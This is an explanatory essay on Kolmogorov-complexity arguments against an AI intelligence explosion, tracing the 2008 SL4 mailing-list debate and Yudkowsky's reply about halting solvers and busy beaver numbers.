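# Kolmogorov-Complexity Arguments Against an Intelligence Explosion and How They Were Received

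## What the complexity ceiling says about programs that rewrite themselves

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the measure independently in the 1960s. One theorem about it states that a program running without input cannot print anything much more complex than itself. Since 2008, some skeptics have argued from this theorem that an AI will gain little by rewriting its own code. Others have replied that the theorem is true but irrelevant.

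### Possible, far, fast

The skeptics dispute an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion".

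That short argument runs together three claims that can come apart.

One claim is that self-improvement is possible at all. The interesting kind is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system also improves its ability to make further improvements. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that such a system "gets better at getting better".

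Self-improvement also need not go far. Yampolskiy's example is a program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own source code. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a case where a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continues forever, the compounded gain is only about 21%, so every generation improves on the last without an explosion. Chalmers needs a further assumption to get an explosion, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), makes the same distinction between "recursively" and "unboundedly" self-improving systems.

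The last claim is that all of this happens quickly. Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability "takeoff", and describe it as fast or slow. Chalmers adds "soon after" to the premises as a separate qualification, and supports it with a further assumption that the later systems will run on much faster hardware than human brains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats speed separately, in a mathematical model of AI research with one term for how strongly better AI feeds back into research, another for how much harder progress gets as capability advances, and a third for the delay before an improvement raises research productivity. A feedback loop with a long delay may advance as far as one with a short delay, but take longer.

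### Measuring a string by its shortest program

In *Algorithmic information theory*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2007) compares two strings of 64 binary digits that help show what the theorem limits. The first is "01" written 32 times, and that description is most of a program for printing it. The second begins 110010000110 and has no visible pattern, so presumably no description of it is shorter than the string itself.

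At 64 digits the difference is small, because even a simple printing loop takes some bits to write. At a million digits it is very large, because the program for the first string needs only a larger loop count, while the program for the second needs about a million bits.

More exactly, fix a universal machine U, meaning a general-purpose computer that can run any program. Then

K(x) = the length of the shortest program p such that U(p) = x.

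K(x) depends slightly on the choice of machine or programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that a compiler can translate programs from one language into another, so switching languages changes K(x) by at most the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. This constant is the "+ c" in the formulas below. Because of it, an exact figure for the complexity of one string means very little, and only differences much larger than the constant are meaningful.

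Most strings are complex. Fewer than one in 2^k strings of a given length can be printed by a program more than k bits shorter than the string, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a million coin tosses is below one in a million. But some strings that look random are simple, such as the digits of π, which a short program can print to any length. No general method can compute K(x) for every string, and in practice it is much easier to show that a string is simple than that it is complex. To show that a string is simple, we only need to give a short program that prints it, which is all the proofs below do.

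### The ceiling, and a long line of successors

The theorem, which this account will call the complexity ceiling, is

K(output) ≤ K(program) + K(input) + c.

Hutter lists it under the name "information non-increase". It can be proved by joining the shortest descriptions of the program and the input with a brief instruction to unpack both, run the program on the input, and print the result. Together these form a program that prints the output. Its length is exactly the right-hand side, with c covering the joining instruction, and the shortest program for the output can't be longer than that.

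The limit on the complexity of a program's output also depends on its input. A tiny program that copies whatever it receives will print an encyclopedia if someone feeds it one. A closed system is a computation that receives no data or random bits after it starts, while an open system keeps receiving data from outside. For a closed system the input term drops out, so the output's complexity can exceed the program's only by the constant.

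A program can write a successor more complex than itself, but only by up to a fixed constant. In June 2008 the data-compression programmer Matt Mahoney (2008) made a stronger claim in *Is there a model for RSI?*, writing that "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer.) Peter de Blanc answered with a counterexample, which Thomas McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quoted and accepted. In it, a machine prints a copy of itself with the model number raised by one, and each copy does the same. This produces infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines are as simple as the first one or simpler. So at some point a machine must print a successor more complex than itself.

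Suppose a program P₁ prints P₂, which prints P₃, and so on. Before printing, each program may perform any computation, such as running simulations, keeping notes or testing a thousand candidates, but it may not receive outside input. Applying the ceiling one step at a time gives only a weak bound on how much complexity can grow, since each generation might add the constant again, and a million generations might add it a million times.

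There is a much better way to count. Every step is the same operation, "run the current program and take what it prints". A single short loop can therefore carry out the whole history, and the only things the loop needs are P₁ and the number of the generation at which to stop. So

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c.

What remains is the cost of writing down n. In binary it takes about log₂ n digits. Nothing in a bare run of digits marks where the number ends and the next piece of the program begins, so the description must also announce how many digits to expect, and the standard code that Grünwald and Vitányi describe spends about 2 log₂ log₂ n bits on the announcement. Put together, this is the logarithmic bound:

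K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c.

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) use the same construction in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*. They combine a fixed simulator with a step number, encoded a little less compactly in about 2 log₂ n bits, and conclude that no fixed architecture can generate irreducible algorithmic information by itself.

For a million generations, log₂ n is about 19.9 and 2 log₂ log₂ n is about 8.6, so the millionth successor's complexity can exceed the first program's by at most about 29 bits, plus the constant. Those 29 bits amount to less than four typed characters. For a billion generations, the limit rises to about 40 bits, plus the constant.

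Downloading a one-megabyte file, which is 8 million bits, can add up to about 8 million bits of complexity to a program at once if the program could not have computed any of the contents itself. (A megabyte of zeros would add almost nothing.) Under the logarithmic bound, a closed system could grow that much only after a number of generations about 2.4 million digits long.

### What the bound leaves out

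Kolmogorov complexity is an odd way to measure an AI, and it leaves out several things one might care about, so those 29 bits may be less damning than they look.

The most conspicuous thing Kolmogorov complexity ignores is running time. The short description of Pₙ works by repeating the entire history from P₁ onward. If that history took a thousand years of computing, repeating it would too, yet K(Pₙ) would be the same as if it took a second. Other measures do count time. Hutter describes one due to Leonid Levin, written Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so running a thousand times longer adds about 10 bits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) criticize ordinary Kolmogorov complexity for assuming an observer with unlimited computing power, which no real observer has.

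The bound also leaves out time, which matters for takeoff. Its n counts generations, so the formula gives the same 29 bits for a million generations whether they take an afternoon or ten thousand years.

Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure usefulness. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that practically every bit in a string of coin tosses counts as information, even though all of it is noise. In a table of astronomical observations, part of the shortest description is the law of gravity and part is measurement error, and K(x) counts both alike. A program could therefore gain 8 million bits of complexity by attaching a file of random data to itself, without getting better at anything. De Blanc's machine is a milder case, since its extra complexity gives it only a longer model number.

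This doesn't refute the skeptics, whose argument depends on the claim that great ability requires a lot of complexity. Junk, such as a file of static, shows only that there can be complexity without ability.

A closed system also has no source of random bits, though much software seems to use them. A physical noise source raises the complexity limit by roughly one bit for each random bit it supplies. The ordinary "random number generator" in a programming language doesn't raise the limit, because it computes all its output from a short starting value, the seed. The complexity of that output is at most that of the seed and generator combined, plus a constant and the bits needed to specify where to stop. A learning program that shuffles its data with such a generator is therefore still a closed system once it has its seed.

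The theorem allows for outside data in its input term, but no theorem can settle whether a given AI receives any. Yampolskiy listed as an open question about RSI whether the process can run in an isolated system or needs contact with the internet, people or other machines. The question of outside data also arises for the data-processing inequality, a related theorem that processing data cannot add information about the data's source. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses this inequality alongside the ceiling in a newer argument about language models.

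### The argument, link by link

With these pieces in place, the case against an intelligence explosion comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. **Closed system.** After it starts, the self-improving program receives no data and no random bits.
2. **Complexity ceiling.** In a closed system, the n-th successor exceeds the first program by only about log n bits.
3. **Complexity premise.** A much more capable program must have much greater Kolmogorov complexity.
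4. **Conclusion.** However many generations go by, no successor is much more capable than the first program.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. The first depends on the arrangement, and may be true of an isolated program but false of a company's AI research department. The second is a mathematical result, which the loop construction proves. The third is a claim about what ability consists of. The proof of the ceiling doesn't support it, so the skeptic has to argue for it separately.

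The conclusion is only that self-improvement does not go far. Some self-improvement is still possible, since a few bits per million generations leave room for some change, and a program might get faster without getting any more complex. The conclusion bears only indirectly on the speed of takeoff, because if there is little to gain, it hardly matters how quickly the gain arrives.

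## Matt Mahoney's challenge on the SL4 mailing list, 2008 to 2010

Mahoney made his claim about Turing machines on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, transhumanism and threats to human survival, so he was addressing people who took an intelligence explosion seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, started the list as an offshoot of an older futurist list, the Extropians. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates SL4's first email to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "shock level 4". A former member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people couldn't think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they knew, and wanted a place to discuss the most shocking kind.

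He came to the subject from data compression. He had earned a PhD at Florida Tech in 2003 and, according to *Matt Mahoney's Home Page*, taught classes there until 2009. His Florida Tech page describes his work on PAQ, a series of top-ranked compression programs, and on a benchmark for compressing large amounts of text. Compression is relevant to AI because a program that predicts text well can also compress it well. Mahoney had argued in 1999 that predicting text is a stricter test for AI than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He had also compared the size of about 30 language models with how well they compressed text. Alan Turing had predicted in 1950 that a machine with a billion bits of memory would show artificial intelligence within 50 years, and Mahoney concluded that Turing's estimate of the memory needed was about right, give or take a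 factor of ten.

Someone who thinks language takes about a billion bits has a reason to accept the complexity premise. Under the logarithmic bound, the number of generations a closed system would need to gain a billion bits has about 300 million digits. But a billion bits of memory can also hold something simple, such as the digits of π.

### A request for a working model

On 15 June 2008 Mahoney asked the list whether anyone had a model of RSI, by which he meant a simulated world where agents make themselves more intelligent. The agents could be much less intelligent than people, and could stop improving when the simulation ran out of computing power. But nobody outside the simulation could tell them how to improve or choose the test that decided which of them were better. The rule against an outside test excluded genetic algorithms, in which a programmer makes random changes to many copies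 of a program and keeps the copies that score best on a test the programmer chose.

Mahoney listed arguments for and against RSI. In its favor, he said that people improve themselves by studying (though he called this "arguably not RSI"), that computers would match the brain's computing power within a few decades, that making a machine more intelligent should be a simple hardware upgrade, and that evolution had produced brains that can learn far more than genes contain. His first argument against it was the complexity ceiling, in the form that allows no increase. He also said that an agent able to make or test a smarter agent would already be that smart, that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200, and that he knew of no example of RSI that didn't rely on evolution.

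The ceiling first appeared as one line in a list, with no proof and no argument that intelligence requires complexity. In the message, Mahoney mainly demanded evidence. He asked why anyone should believe that humans were about to start RSI in the real world if nobody could get it to work in a toy one.

The lack of a toy model is weak evidence against recursive self-improvement (RSI) if RSI only starts above some level of ability. Yampolskiy writes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015) that nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed to begin, and guesses that it may be about human level. If that guess is right, every toy simulation would fail even if RSI is possible.

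### Duels and puzzles

Stuart Armstrong, later an AI safety researcher, offered some toy models, which he admitted were crude. He argued that he had shown separately that very simple agents can improve themselves without evolution and that there are rough ways to measure intelligence above the human level. He called the missing connection between the two results "the big hole".

In a reply on 20 June, Mahoney described the toy models as "artificially crippled agents", which suggests that Armstrong had given his agents a handicap to remove. Mahoney objected that this wasn't RSI unless the agents could tell whether their offspring were free of the handicap. He also pointed out that such agents can never do better than the uncrippled agent their designer started from.

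Mahoney doubted the measurements too. Members had suggested tests such as winning an election or producing a blockbuster movie, but millions of voters or moviegoers judge those tests, and together they are more intelligent than any one person. He asked who would judge something more intelligent than all of humanity together.

He then tried to answer his own challenge, using tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. One was to factor the product of two random 1,000-digit primes. Another was to find a shorter program that prints a given snapshot of Wikipedia, which would lower the known upper bound on the snapshot's Kolmogorov complexity.

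In Mahoney's simplest model, an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies. After many rounds, the survivor should play very well. Mahoney saw two problems. An altered copy might break the rules, for example by killing its opponent after losing its queen. Even if no agent cheats, they may eventually solve chess completely, after which they could not improve any further. An agent could still surpass every human player long before then.

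A test that asks an agent to factor ever longer numbers would have no maximum score, but Mahoney objected that nobody can prove such problems are hard. People believe factoring is hard because many have tried and failed to find a fast method, so an agent that succeeds has only shown itself a little smarter than the people who failed. (Mathematicians have proved that some problems are hard, but none of the known ones has solutions that are also easy to check.) Even a proof wouldn't be enough, he argued, because a hard type of problem can have easy cases. It is hard in general to find numbers in a list that add up to zero, but it is easy if the list contains both −1 and 1. Mahoney concluded that picking out the hard cases takes as much intelligence as solving them.

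His own factoring example is evidence against that conclusion. A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, and as far as anyone knows the product is very hard to factor. Cryptographers rely on this gap between setting a problem and solving it. An agent that factors longer numbers than its parent in the same time has also made progress, whether or not anyone has proved that factoring is hard.

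In Mahoney's last proposal, the agents make up their own puzzles and again play to the death. He thought this might be simple enough to try in software, but he expected it to fail. Random changes make most children less intelligent than their parents, and he expected the duels to be too unreliable a test of intelligence to offset that decline.

None of these objections uses Kolmogorov complexity. In June, Mahoney was mostly worried about how an agent could recognize a better agent, which would be a problem even if programs could add any amount of complexity.

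### The machine with a model number

The claim of a flat ceiling stood for about a week. Another member, Mark Nuzzolilo, based a reply on it, and Peter de Blanc answered on 22 June that the claim was false. His counterexample was the machine that prints a copy of itself with the model number raised by one.

The proof, which McCabe quoted in full two days later, relies on the line of machines being endless and on only finitely many machines being as simple as machine 1. The line must therefore include a machine more complex than machine 1. The machine that printed the first such machine is no more complex than machine 1, so it printed a machine more complex than itself.

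The proof doesn't show which machine that is, but counting programs gives an upper limit. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) programs of K bits or fewer. If machine 1 has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the increase must therefore come by machine 2^1001, a number with 302 digits, though it probably comes much sooner.

All this is consistent with the logarithmic bound, since the machines differ only in their numbers. A machine can't be much simpler than its number either, because a short program can read the number off the machine:

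K(n) ≤ K(machine n) + c.

Most numbers have no description much shorter than their digits, so for most n the machine's complexity is about log₂ n or a little more. De Blanc's machine therefore gains complexity about as fast as a closed system can.

It doesn't gain steadily, though. A typical 100-digit model number takes about 330 bits to describe, but 1 followed by 100 zeros takes very few, so the machine with that number is simpler than most of the machines before it.

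The correction barely weakens the skeptic's argument, because "no increase" becomes "almost no increase". McCabe told de Blanc that the proof was correct but "isn't really the point", and linked to a statement of the ceiling that included the constant. He accepted that theorem but rejected the other two premises. He wrote that complexity isn't what people want from an AI, since a billion PCs are hardly more complex than one, and that real devices take in so much complex input that the limit hardly applies to them.

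### A program that improves forever

On 14 September Mahoney produced a model himself. He announced that he had written a self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial", and a draft paper with a rigorous definition of RSI. A later version of the paper, *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*, dates from 2010. This report relies on Yampolskiy's summary of it.

In the paper, a goal is a rule G that scores every whole number a program might print. P(t) is the number that program P prints when it receives t as input and has t steps to run, or 0 if it doesn't finish in time. P has the goal G if, beyond some point, extra time never lowers its score and enough extra time always raises it.

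Program Q improves on program P if both have the goal and Q scores higher for at least one time limit. (A further condition concerns later times, presumably to stop P from overtaking Q for good.) An improving sequence is an endless series P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which every program improves on the one before it. Mahoney also allows the special input −1, for which a program prints another program instead of an answer. P₁ is an RSI program if

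Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i,

and the resulting series is an improving sequence.

Reddy (2020) uses the same definition in *Artificial Superintelligence* and gives the example of a program that searches for large primes within t steps. The program might vary its own code and test whether the changes lead to larger primes.

But a program can meet the definition without searching for anything. Suppose the score is the number printed, and consider a version of de Blanc's machine in which machine i prints t + i when it receives t, and prints a copy of itself with the next model number when it receives −1. Each machine scores 1 more than the one before it, except at very small t, when there isn't time to finish. This continues forever, so the first machine is an RSI program.

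Mahoney also proved that the complexity of Pₙ is O(log n), a more compact way of writing the logarithmic bound. It means that the complexity grows no faster than some fixed multiple of log n. The notation omits the complexity of P₁ because it stays the same as n grows, but it may be very large. The bound would still be O(log n) if P₁ started with a billion bits of knowledge about the world.

De Blanc's counterexample came before this result but may not have prompted it. Mahoney may have found the logarithm while working out a proof.

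The result doesn't limit how well the programs do at their goal. In the t + i example, the millionth program scores 999,999 points more than the first, but its complexity is at most about 29 bits greater, plus the constant. Mahoney still needs the complexity premise to get from the logarithmic bound on complexity to a limit on ability. He could reasonably reply that adding two numbers takes hardly any knowledge, while predicting English text takes a lot. But then the argument depends on how much knowledge each goal requires, which the definition of RSI doesn't specify.

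### What counts as self-improvement

The day after the announcement, a member who signed as Denis objected to the idea of a program "rewriting itself". Denis (2008) argued in *A model of RSI* that there is no real difference between a program and its data. His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. A program that solves it keeps a changing list of the moves still to make. Someone who watched only that list might think a program was rewriting itself, but the program that produces the list stays the same.

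The loop used to prove the logarithmic bound makes Denis's point more general, because it can give all the answers that the self-rewriting series gives without ever changing its own code.

Mahoney agreed. On 16 September he wrote that under his paper's definitions there was no difference between RSI and an ordinary program that does better when it has more time. He then asked how anyone could define RSI in a meaningful way, and tried to do it with examples. He might count these as self-improvement:

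- accumulating knowledge about how to accumulate and use knowledge
- books on how to write books
- using computers to design software and faster computers
- genetically engineering people to have larger brains

He did not count machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, or economic development as RSI, because he wanted the term to cover only improvement that "does not make use of external information not available at the start". The agents also had to know their goal and how to test whether they or their offspring were getting closer to it.

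This message matters more for the debate than the proof does, because it makes the closed-system premise part of the definition of "RSI". If a process counts as RSI only when it uses no new information, the ceiling applies to all RSI by definition. But most people use the term much more broadly. Mahoney's definition excludes machine learning, and nearly all present-day AI systems gain their abilities by learning from data.

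His examples don't fit the rule very well either. People who write books about writing learn from other people's books and from their own readers. Engineers who design faster computers have to measure real chips, and every measurement is new information. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude these cases along with machine learning.

Mahoney explained the exclusions mostly in terms of goals. He wrote that a teacher has different goals from a student, and that evolution favors competitive fitness while animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive. But an agent can have a single goal, know exactly how to test its progress, and still learn from experiments. Such an agent passes Mahoney's test about goals, but the logarithmic bound doesn't apply to it, because the bound depends only on whether information comes in. Mahoney ended by asking how to express his idea as a property of Turing machines,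 so he didn't regard the matter as settled.

Denis returned to the argument on 12 October with a different idea of what improves. In his scheme, a general problem solver finds the shortest program that defines a problem, converts it into one that can run on the available computer, and runs it. Self-improvement then means doing these three steps with less time and memory. Denis thought that finding the shortest program was the main obstacle, and that the method was too general to be useful. He proposed to speed it up by adding knowledge about the kinds of problems that occur in practice. His improved program would be faster and contain more knowledge about the world, while the logarithmic bound does not measure speed and applies only if no new knowledge comes in.

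People who expected an intelligence explosion weren't usually thinking of a sealed program. Good's argument requires only that machines design better machines, and doesn't limit what they read or measure along the way. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research whom Yampolskiy (2015) quotes, expected "a rapid evolutionary process" once programs could really improve themselves. Minsky may have meant "evolutionary" loosely, but evolution is on Mahoney's list of exclusions. Even Mahoney's June description of the singularity included people who upload their minds to computers and add memory, faster processors and "more I/O" (input and output). More input brings in outside information, and faster processors can improve performance with almost no change in complexity.

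The result does apply to a program with no connection to the outside world. Such a program can't learn who won an election held after it started by rewriting itself, no matter how many times, unless the answer follows from what it already contains. It could still get much better at chess or factoring, the tests Mahoney had proposed in June, because the rules of both fit on a page and everything else it needs can be computed from them.

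## The halting-problem version and Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply

Chess and factoring suit a closed system because their rules are short. For at least one other task, predicting which programs will stop, the complexity premise is provably true. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) answered an argument against self-improvement that relies on this task. The post appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias on 3 November 2008, seven weeks after Mahoney tried to define RSI, and drew 78 comments, one of which corrected a mathematical error.

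### A task that does need complexity

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one. Determining whether it stops would settle whether the theorem is true, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it is.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any proposed solver S, we can write a program D that uses a copy of S to predict what D itself will do. D then runs forever if S predicts that it will stop, and stops if S predicts that it will run forever, so S is wrong about D.

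D consists of S plus a fixed set of instructions, so it is only slightly longer than S. If a solver is right about every program of up to N bits, D must be longer than N bits, and therefore

N < K(solver) + c.

A solver that handles every program of up to a million bits must have a complexity of about a million bits. Mahoney had no proof that ability requires complexity, but there is one for the halting problem. Since a closed system gains at most about 29 bits of complexity (plus the constant) in a million generations, the upper limit on its halting ability can't rise by much more than that.

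The next step in the argument Yudkowsky attacks is that a mind can only grow by taking in complexity through its senses. He didn't name anyone who held this view. In the comments, Roko asked for an example and called the argument "obviously silly", because people and AIs do receive sensory input and nobody would claim that self-improvement has to happen without it. But Mahoney had come close to claiming this in September, when he refused to count anything that used outside information as RSI. Roko later thanked another commenter, Nick Tarleton, and joked about the evenings he would now have to spend with the SL4 archives.

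### A universe in 500 bits

Yudkowsky first distinguishes Kolmogorov complexity from the everyday idea of something big and intricate. A program that simulated our universe from beginning to end would need little more than the laws of physics. He puts its length at 500 bits, "or whatever the size of the true laws of physics". Earth is far more complex than the universe that contains it, because a program that prints only Earth needs both the laws and directions for finding Earth. Similarly, a few lines of code can print every possible book of a million letters, but a program that prints one particular book usually has to be about as long as the book.

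Several commenters disputed the figure of 500 bits. They argued that the initial state of the universe might take a great many bits to describe, and that if quantum events are truly random, new information constantly appears everywhere. Tim Tyler added that describing the universe at one moment also requires specifying how many moments have passed, which takes about the logarithm of that number in bits. This is the log n term in the logarithmic bound. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the whole of history, which needs no stopping point. Elsewhere in the post, he states the ceiling as a constant, the form that de Blanc had refuted on SL4 in June, but the difference of a few dozen bits does not affect his argument.

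Yudkowsky's main example needs only some short program that unfolds into a universe with intelligent life, so the exact size of our own universe doesn't matter. Imagine that someone writes such a program in 400 bits and runs it on a computer with unlimited power. Life evolves inside the simulation, develops science and spreads between galaxies. After trillions of years or far longer, a network of superintelligences fills that universe. The programmer then flashes a giant message across it, containing a problem and a threat to destroy everything if the answer is wrong.

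By the complexity ceiling, this civilization and all it has ever learned amount to about 400 bits. The programmer is much more complex, because it takes far more than 400 bits to single out one particular human brain. Yet we would expect the civilization to be much better at solving the problem. If that is right, the complexity premise is false as a general claim, since the simpler of the two is the more capable. (Anatoly Vorobey drew a different moral from such cases, namely that Kolmogorov complexity fails to capture what people mean by "complex".)

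Yudkowsky traces the civilization's mathematical ability to causes inside the simulation. Its members formed beliefs by observing things, including the outputs of their own calculators, and interpreted each observation using what they already believed. The first minds got their habits of learning from natural selection, which keeps what works, and natural selection followed from the simulated physics. Human mathematics has the same kind of history, so if our universe receives nothing from outside, people also learned mathematics inside a closed system.

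The example is speculative because nobody has run a 400-bit universe and observed what lives in it. A less speculative program illustrates much the same point. It lists every possible proof in order of length, checks each one, and prints those that are valid. This program can be quite short, but given enough time it will prove every theorem that any mathematician could prove from the same axioms.

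Both examples use absurd amounts of computing. Yudkowsky admits that a mind running on a laptop might be more limited in practice. A skeptic could therefore adopt the weaker premise that a program needs a lot of complexity to be capable within a reasonable time. The simulated civilization also takes trillions of years to develop, so it illustrates how far a closed system might go but has no bearing on how quickly it would get there.

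### What a mind could learn by looking out

The skeptic advises an AI that wants to solve the halting problem for larger programs to take in complexity from outside. Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur. A solver for programs of N bits must have about N bits of complexity, but adding complexity doesn't by itself make a better solver.

He gives the example of a simulated evolution with 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth. After a trillion years, the program prints the winner, which is no more complex than the rules of the tournament, however intricate it looks. If an experimenter had made a few million random changes along the way, the complexity of the system would have risen sharply without benefiting any organism. Changes made for a purpose would have added less complexity, because a short statement of the purpose would account for many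 of them.

This answers only half of the skeptic's case. The skeptic can show that a closed system is stuck with two claims, both proved: greater halting ability requires greater complexity, and a closed system can't gain much complexity. Neither claim requires that complexity always bring ability. Yudkowsky therefore has to address the limit itself. He says that it is far above any level we would recognize as stuck, and that opening the system would hardly help anyone get past it.

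To explain why opening the system wouldn't help, he imagines a light in the sky that flashes on or off to show whether each program halts. A mind that watched the light would have the right answers but couldn't tell that they were right. Its builder would have had to make it trust the light, and the light would have to happen to be accurate. No such light exists in a universe with computable laws.

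In Yudkowsky's view, ordinary experience doesn't help either. Suppose a mind saw a brilliant proof written in the sky, one it would never have thought of. A closed system with unlimited memory could find the same proof by working through every possible sensory experience up to some length, together with its own reactions. It could also simulate whole universes and copy the books people wrote in them. None of this would raise its Kolmogorov complexity.

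This is almost the opposite of McCabe's answer on SL4. McCabe thought the ceiling hardly matters because real devices take in so much data. Yudkowsky thinks that even a mind with no data could become an extraordinary mathematician, and that looking at the real stars mainly helps you find out where in the universe you are.

However, an AI may mostly need to find out where it is. A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Will pointed out that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in one geometry but not in others. A civilization that knew every theorem of every geometry still wouldn't know which geometry described the space around it. Yudkowsky replied that mathematical truths are about which axioms imply which theorems. That is a fair answer about mathematics, but a machine that designs medicines or computer chips also needs to know which theorems apply, and his argument doesn't show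 that it could learn this without observing the world.

### Could a mind check the light?

Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky had made an important error about the light in the sky, though not one that damaged the main argument. Dai argued that a mind could test such a source instead of having to trust it from birth.

Nobody can directly check the answer "this program never halts", so Dai proposed making the source produce proofs. To get a proof of some statement, we write one program for each binary digit of the proof. Each program searches through all possible proofs until it finds one for the statement, then halts if its own digit of that proof is 1 and runs forever if it is 0. The source tells us which of these programs halt, and its answers spell out the proof digit by digit. We can then check the proof ourselves. After enough successes, it would be reasonable to believe the source even when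 we can't check its answers.

Yudkowsky answered that the evidence would have to favor a real halting oracle over something only slightly smarter than the person asking. He allowed that it might, for example in a universe whose physics seemed to permit perfect time loops. So he no longer insisted that trust in the oracle be inborn, but the mind still had to find something magical to observe.

Dai also brought up the P versus NP problem, which is more relevant to real machines, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson developed the point. Aaronson's explainer *P vs. NP for Dummies* presents the problem as a finite version of what Kurt Gödel and Turing discovered about unprovable statements and unsolvable problems. The question is roughly whether some statements have short proofs that nobody can find in a reasonable time. A time is "reasonable" if the number of steps grows no faster than some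 fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

If P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, finding a proof can be vastly harder than checking it. An environment that supplies proofs could then increase a mind's mathematical ability exponentially, and the mind wouldn't need to take the proofs on trust because it could check each one.

Yudkowsky replied that the whole discussion assumed unlimited (though finite) computing power, and that without it a larger environment could "of course" outsmart you. Aaronson objected to the "of course", because if P were equal to PSPACE, a computer could solve in a reasonable time any problem it can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. An all-powerful machine can convince a limited checker of the answers to those problems but nothing harder, so the checker could have worked out for itself everything the machine could prove to it, and superintelligent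 machines could demonstrate their superiority only to one another.

Yudkowsky complained that most people would be just as impressed by a machine that took N^googol steps as by one that took 2^N, although only 2^N is exponential. (A googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros.) Aaronson answered that nobody knew whether any problem takes N^googol steps to solve but only N steps to check.

Yudkowsky was right about his model, in which a sealed mind has unlimited time. But real AIs have limited computing power, so Aaronson's point matters more for them. Such an AI can learn a great deal of mathematics by reading a proof that took someone else years to find. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) later argued that the time and other resources a computation requires matter to philosophy, including to questions about mathematical knowledge.

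### The limit at Busy-Beaver(100)

Yudkowsky accepts that a closed system has a limit, and he uses the busy beaver numbers to estimate it roughly. A Turing machine follows a table of rules, and each row is called a state. The nth busy beaver number, BB(n), is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping when it starts with a blank memory tape, excluding machines that never stop.

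Anyone who knew BB(100) could solve the halting problem for every 100-state machine that starts on a blank tape. They would run the machine for BB(100) steps, and if it was still running after that, it would never halt. But the busy beaver numbers grow faster than any function a computer can calculate, and mathematicians have worked out only the first few.

Yudkowsky wonders which of these numbers humanity's descendants would agree on if they had infinite space and time. He guesses BB(15), or perhaps BB(20), but "surely not 100". His reason is a version of Turing's proof. Suppose a 60-state machine simulates a universe, and a civilization inside it announces the correct value of BB(100). If we can add fewer than 40 states to make the machine wait for the announcement, count down from the announced number, and then stop, the result is a machine with fewer than 100 states that runs for longer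 than BB(100) steps. That is impossible, so the announcement must have been wrong.

He concludes that, if the known laws of physics are true, a self-improving mind without senses shouldn't get beyond the mathematical level of an "up-arrow-sized" civilization, and so shouldn't be able to solve Busy-Beaver(100). Up-arrows are a notation for numbers too large to write with ordinary powers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3 about 7.6 trillion levels high.

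A limit like that still allows an intelligence explosion, which in Good's version only requires machines to far surpass human ability. If the whole universe runs on short, computable laws, the limit also applies to people with telescopes, not just to sealed AIs.

The guess of 15 or 20 also suggests that the halting problem is a poor measure of intelligence. A civilization of unimaginable size might be only a dozen or so states ahead of human mathematicians. The skeptic has a proof that this ability requires complexity, but even that civilization would barely have the ability, and it seems to have little to do with whether a machine can design a better machine.

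### The 500-state machine

One claim in the post was wrong. The proof about halting solvers gives an upper limit, and Yudkowsky wanted to stress that actual solvers fall far short of it. He wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if any 500-state Turing machine could solve the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states.

A commenter named Boris replied that a 500-state machine can decide whether any machine of up to 400 states halts. It computes a number larger than BB(400), runs the smaller machine for that many steps, and outputs "doesn't halt" if the smaller machine is still running. Boris estimated that this would take about 400 states to compute the number and fewer than 100 for everything else.

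Another commenter, Douglas, asked whether the first step was impossible, since no general method can compute busy beaver numbers. But Boris had claimed only that the machine exists, and a commenter called Pengvado explained why it should. Among all the 400-state machines that halt, one runs longest. A universal machine that simulates it and counts its steps will arrive at BB(400), although we have no way of knowing which 400-state machine to give it.

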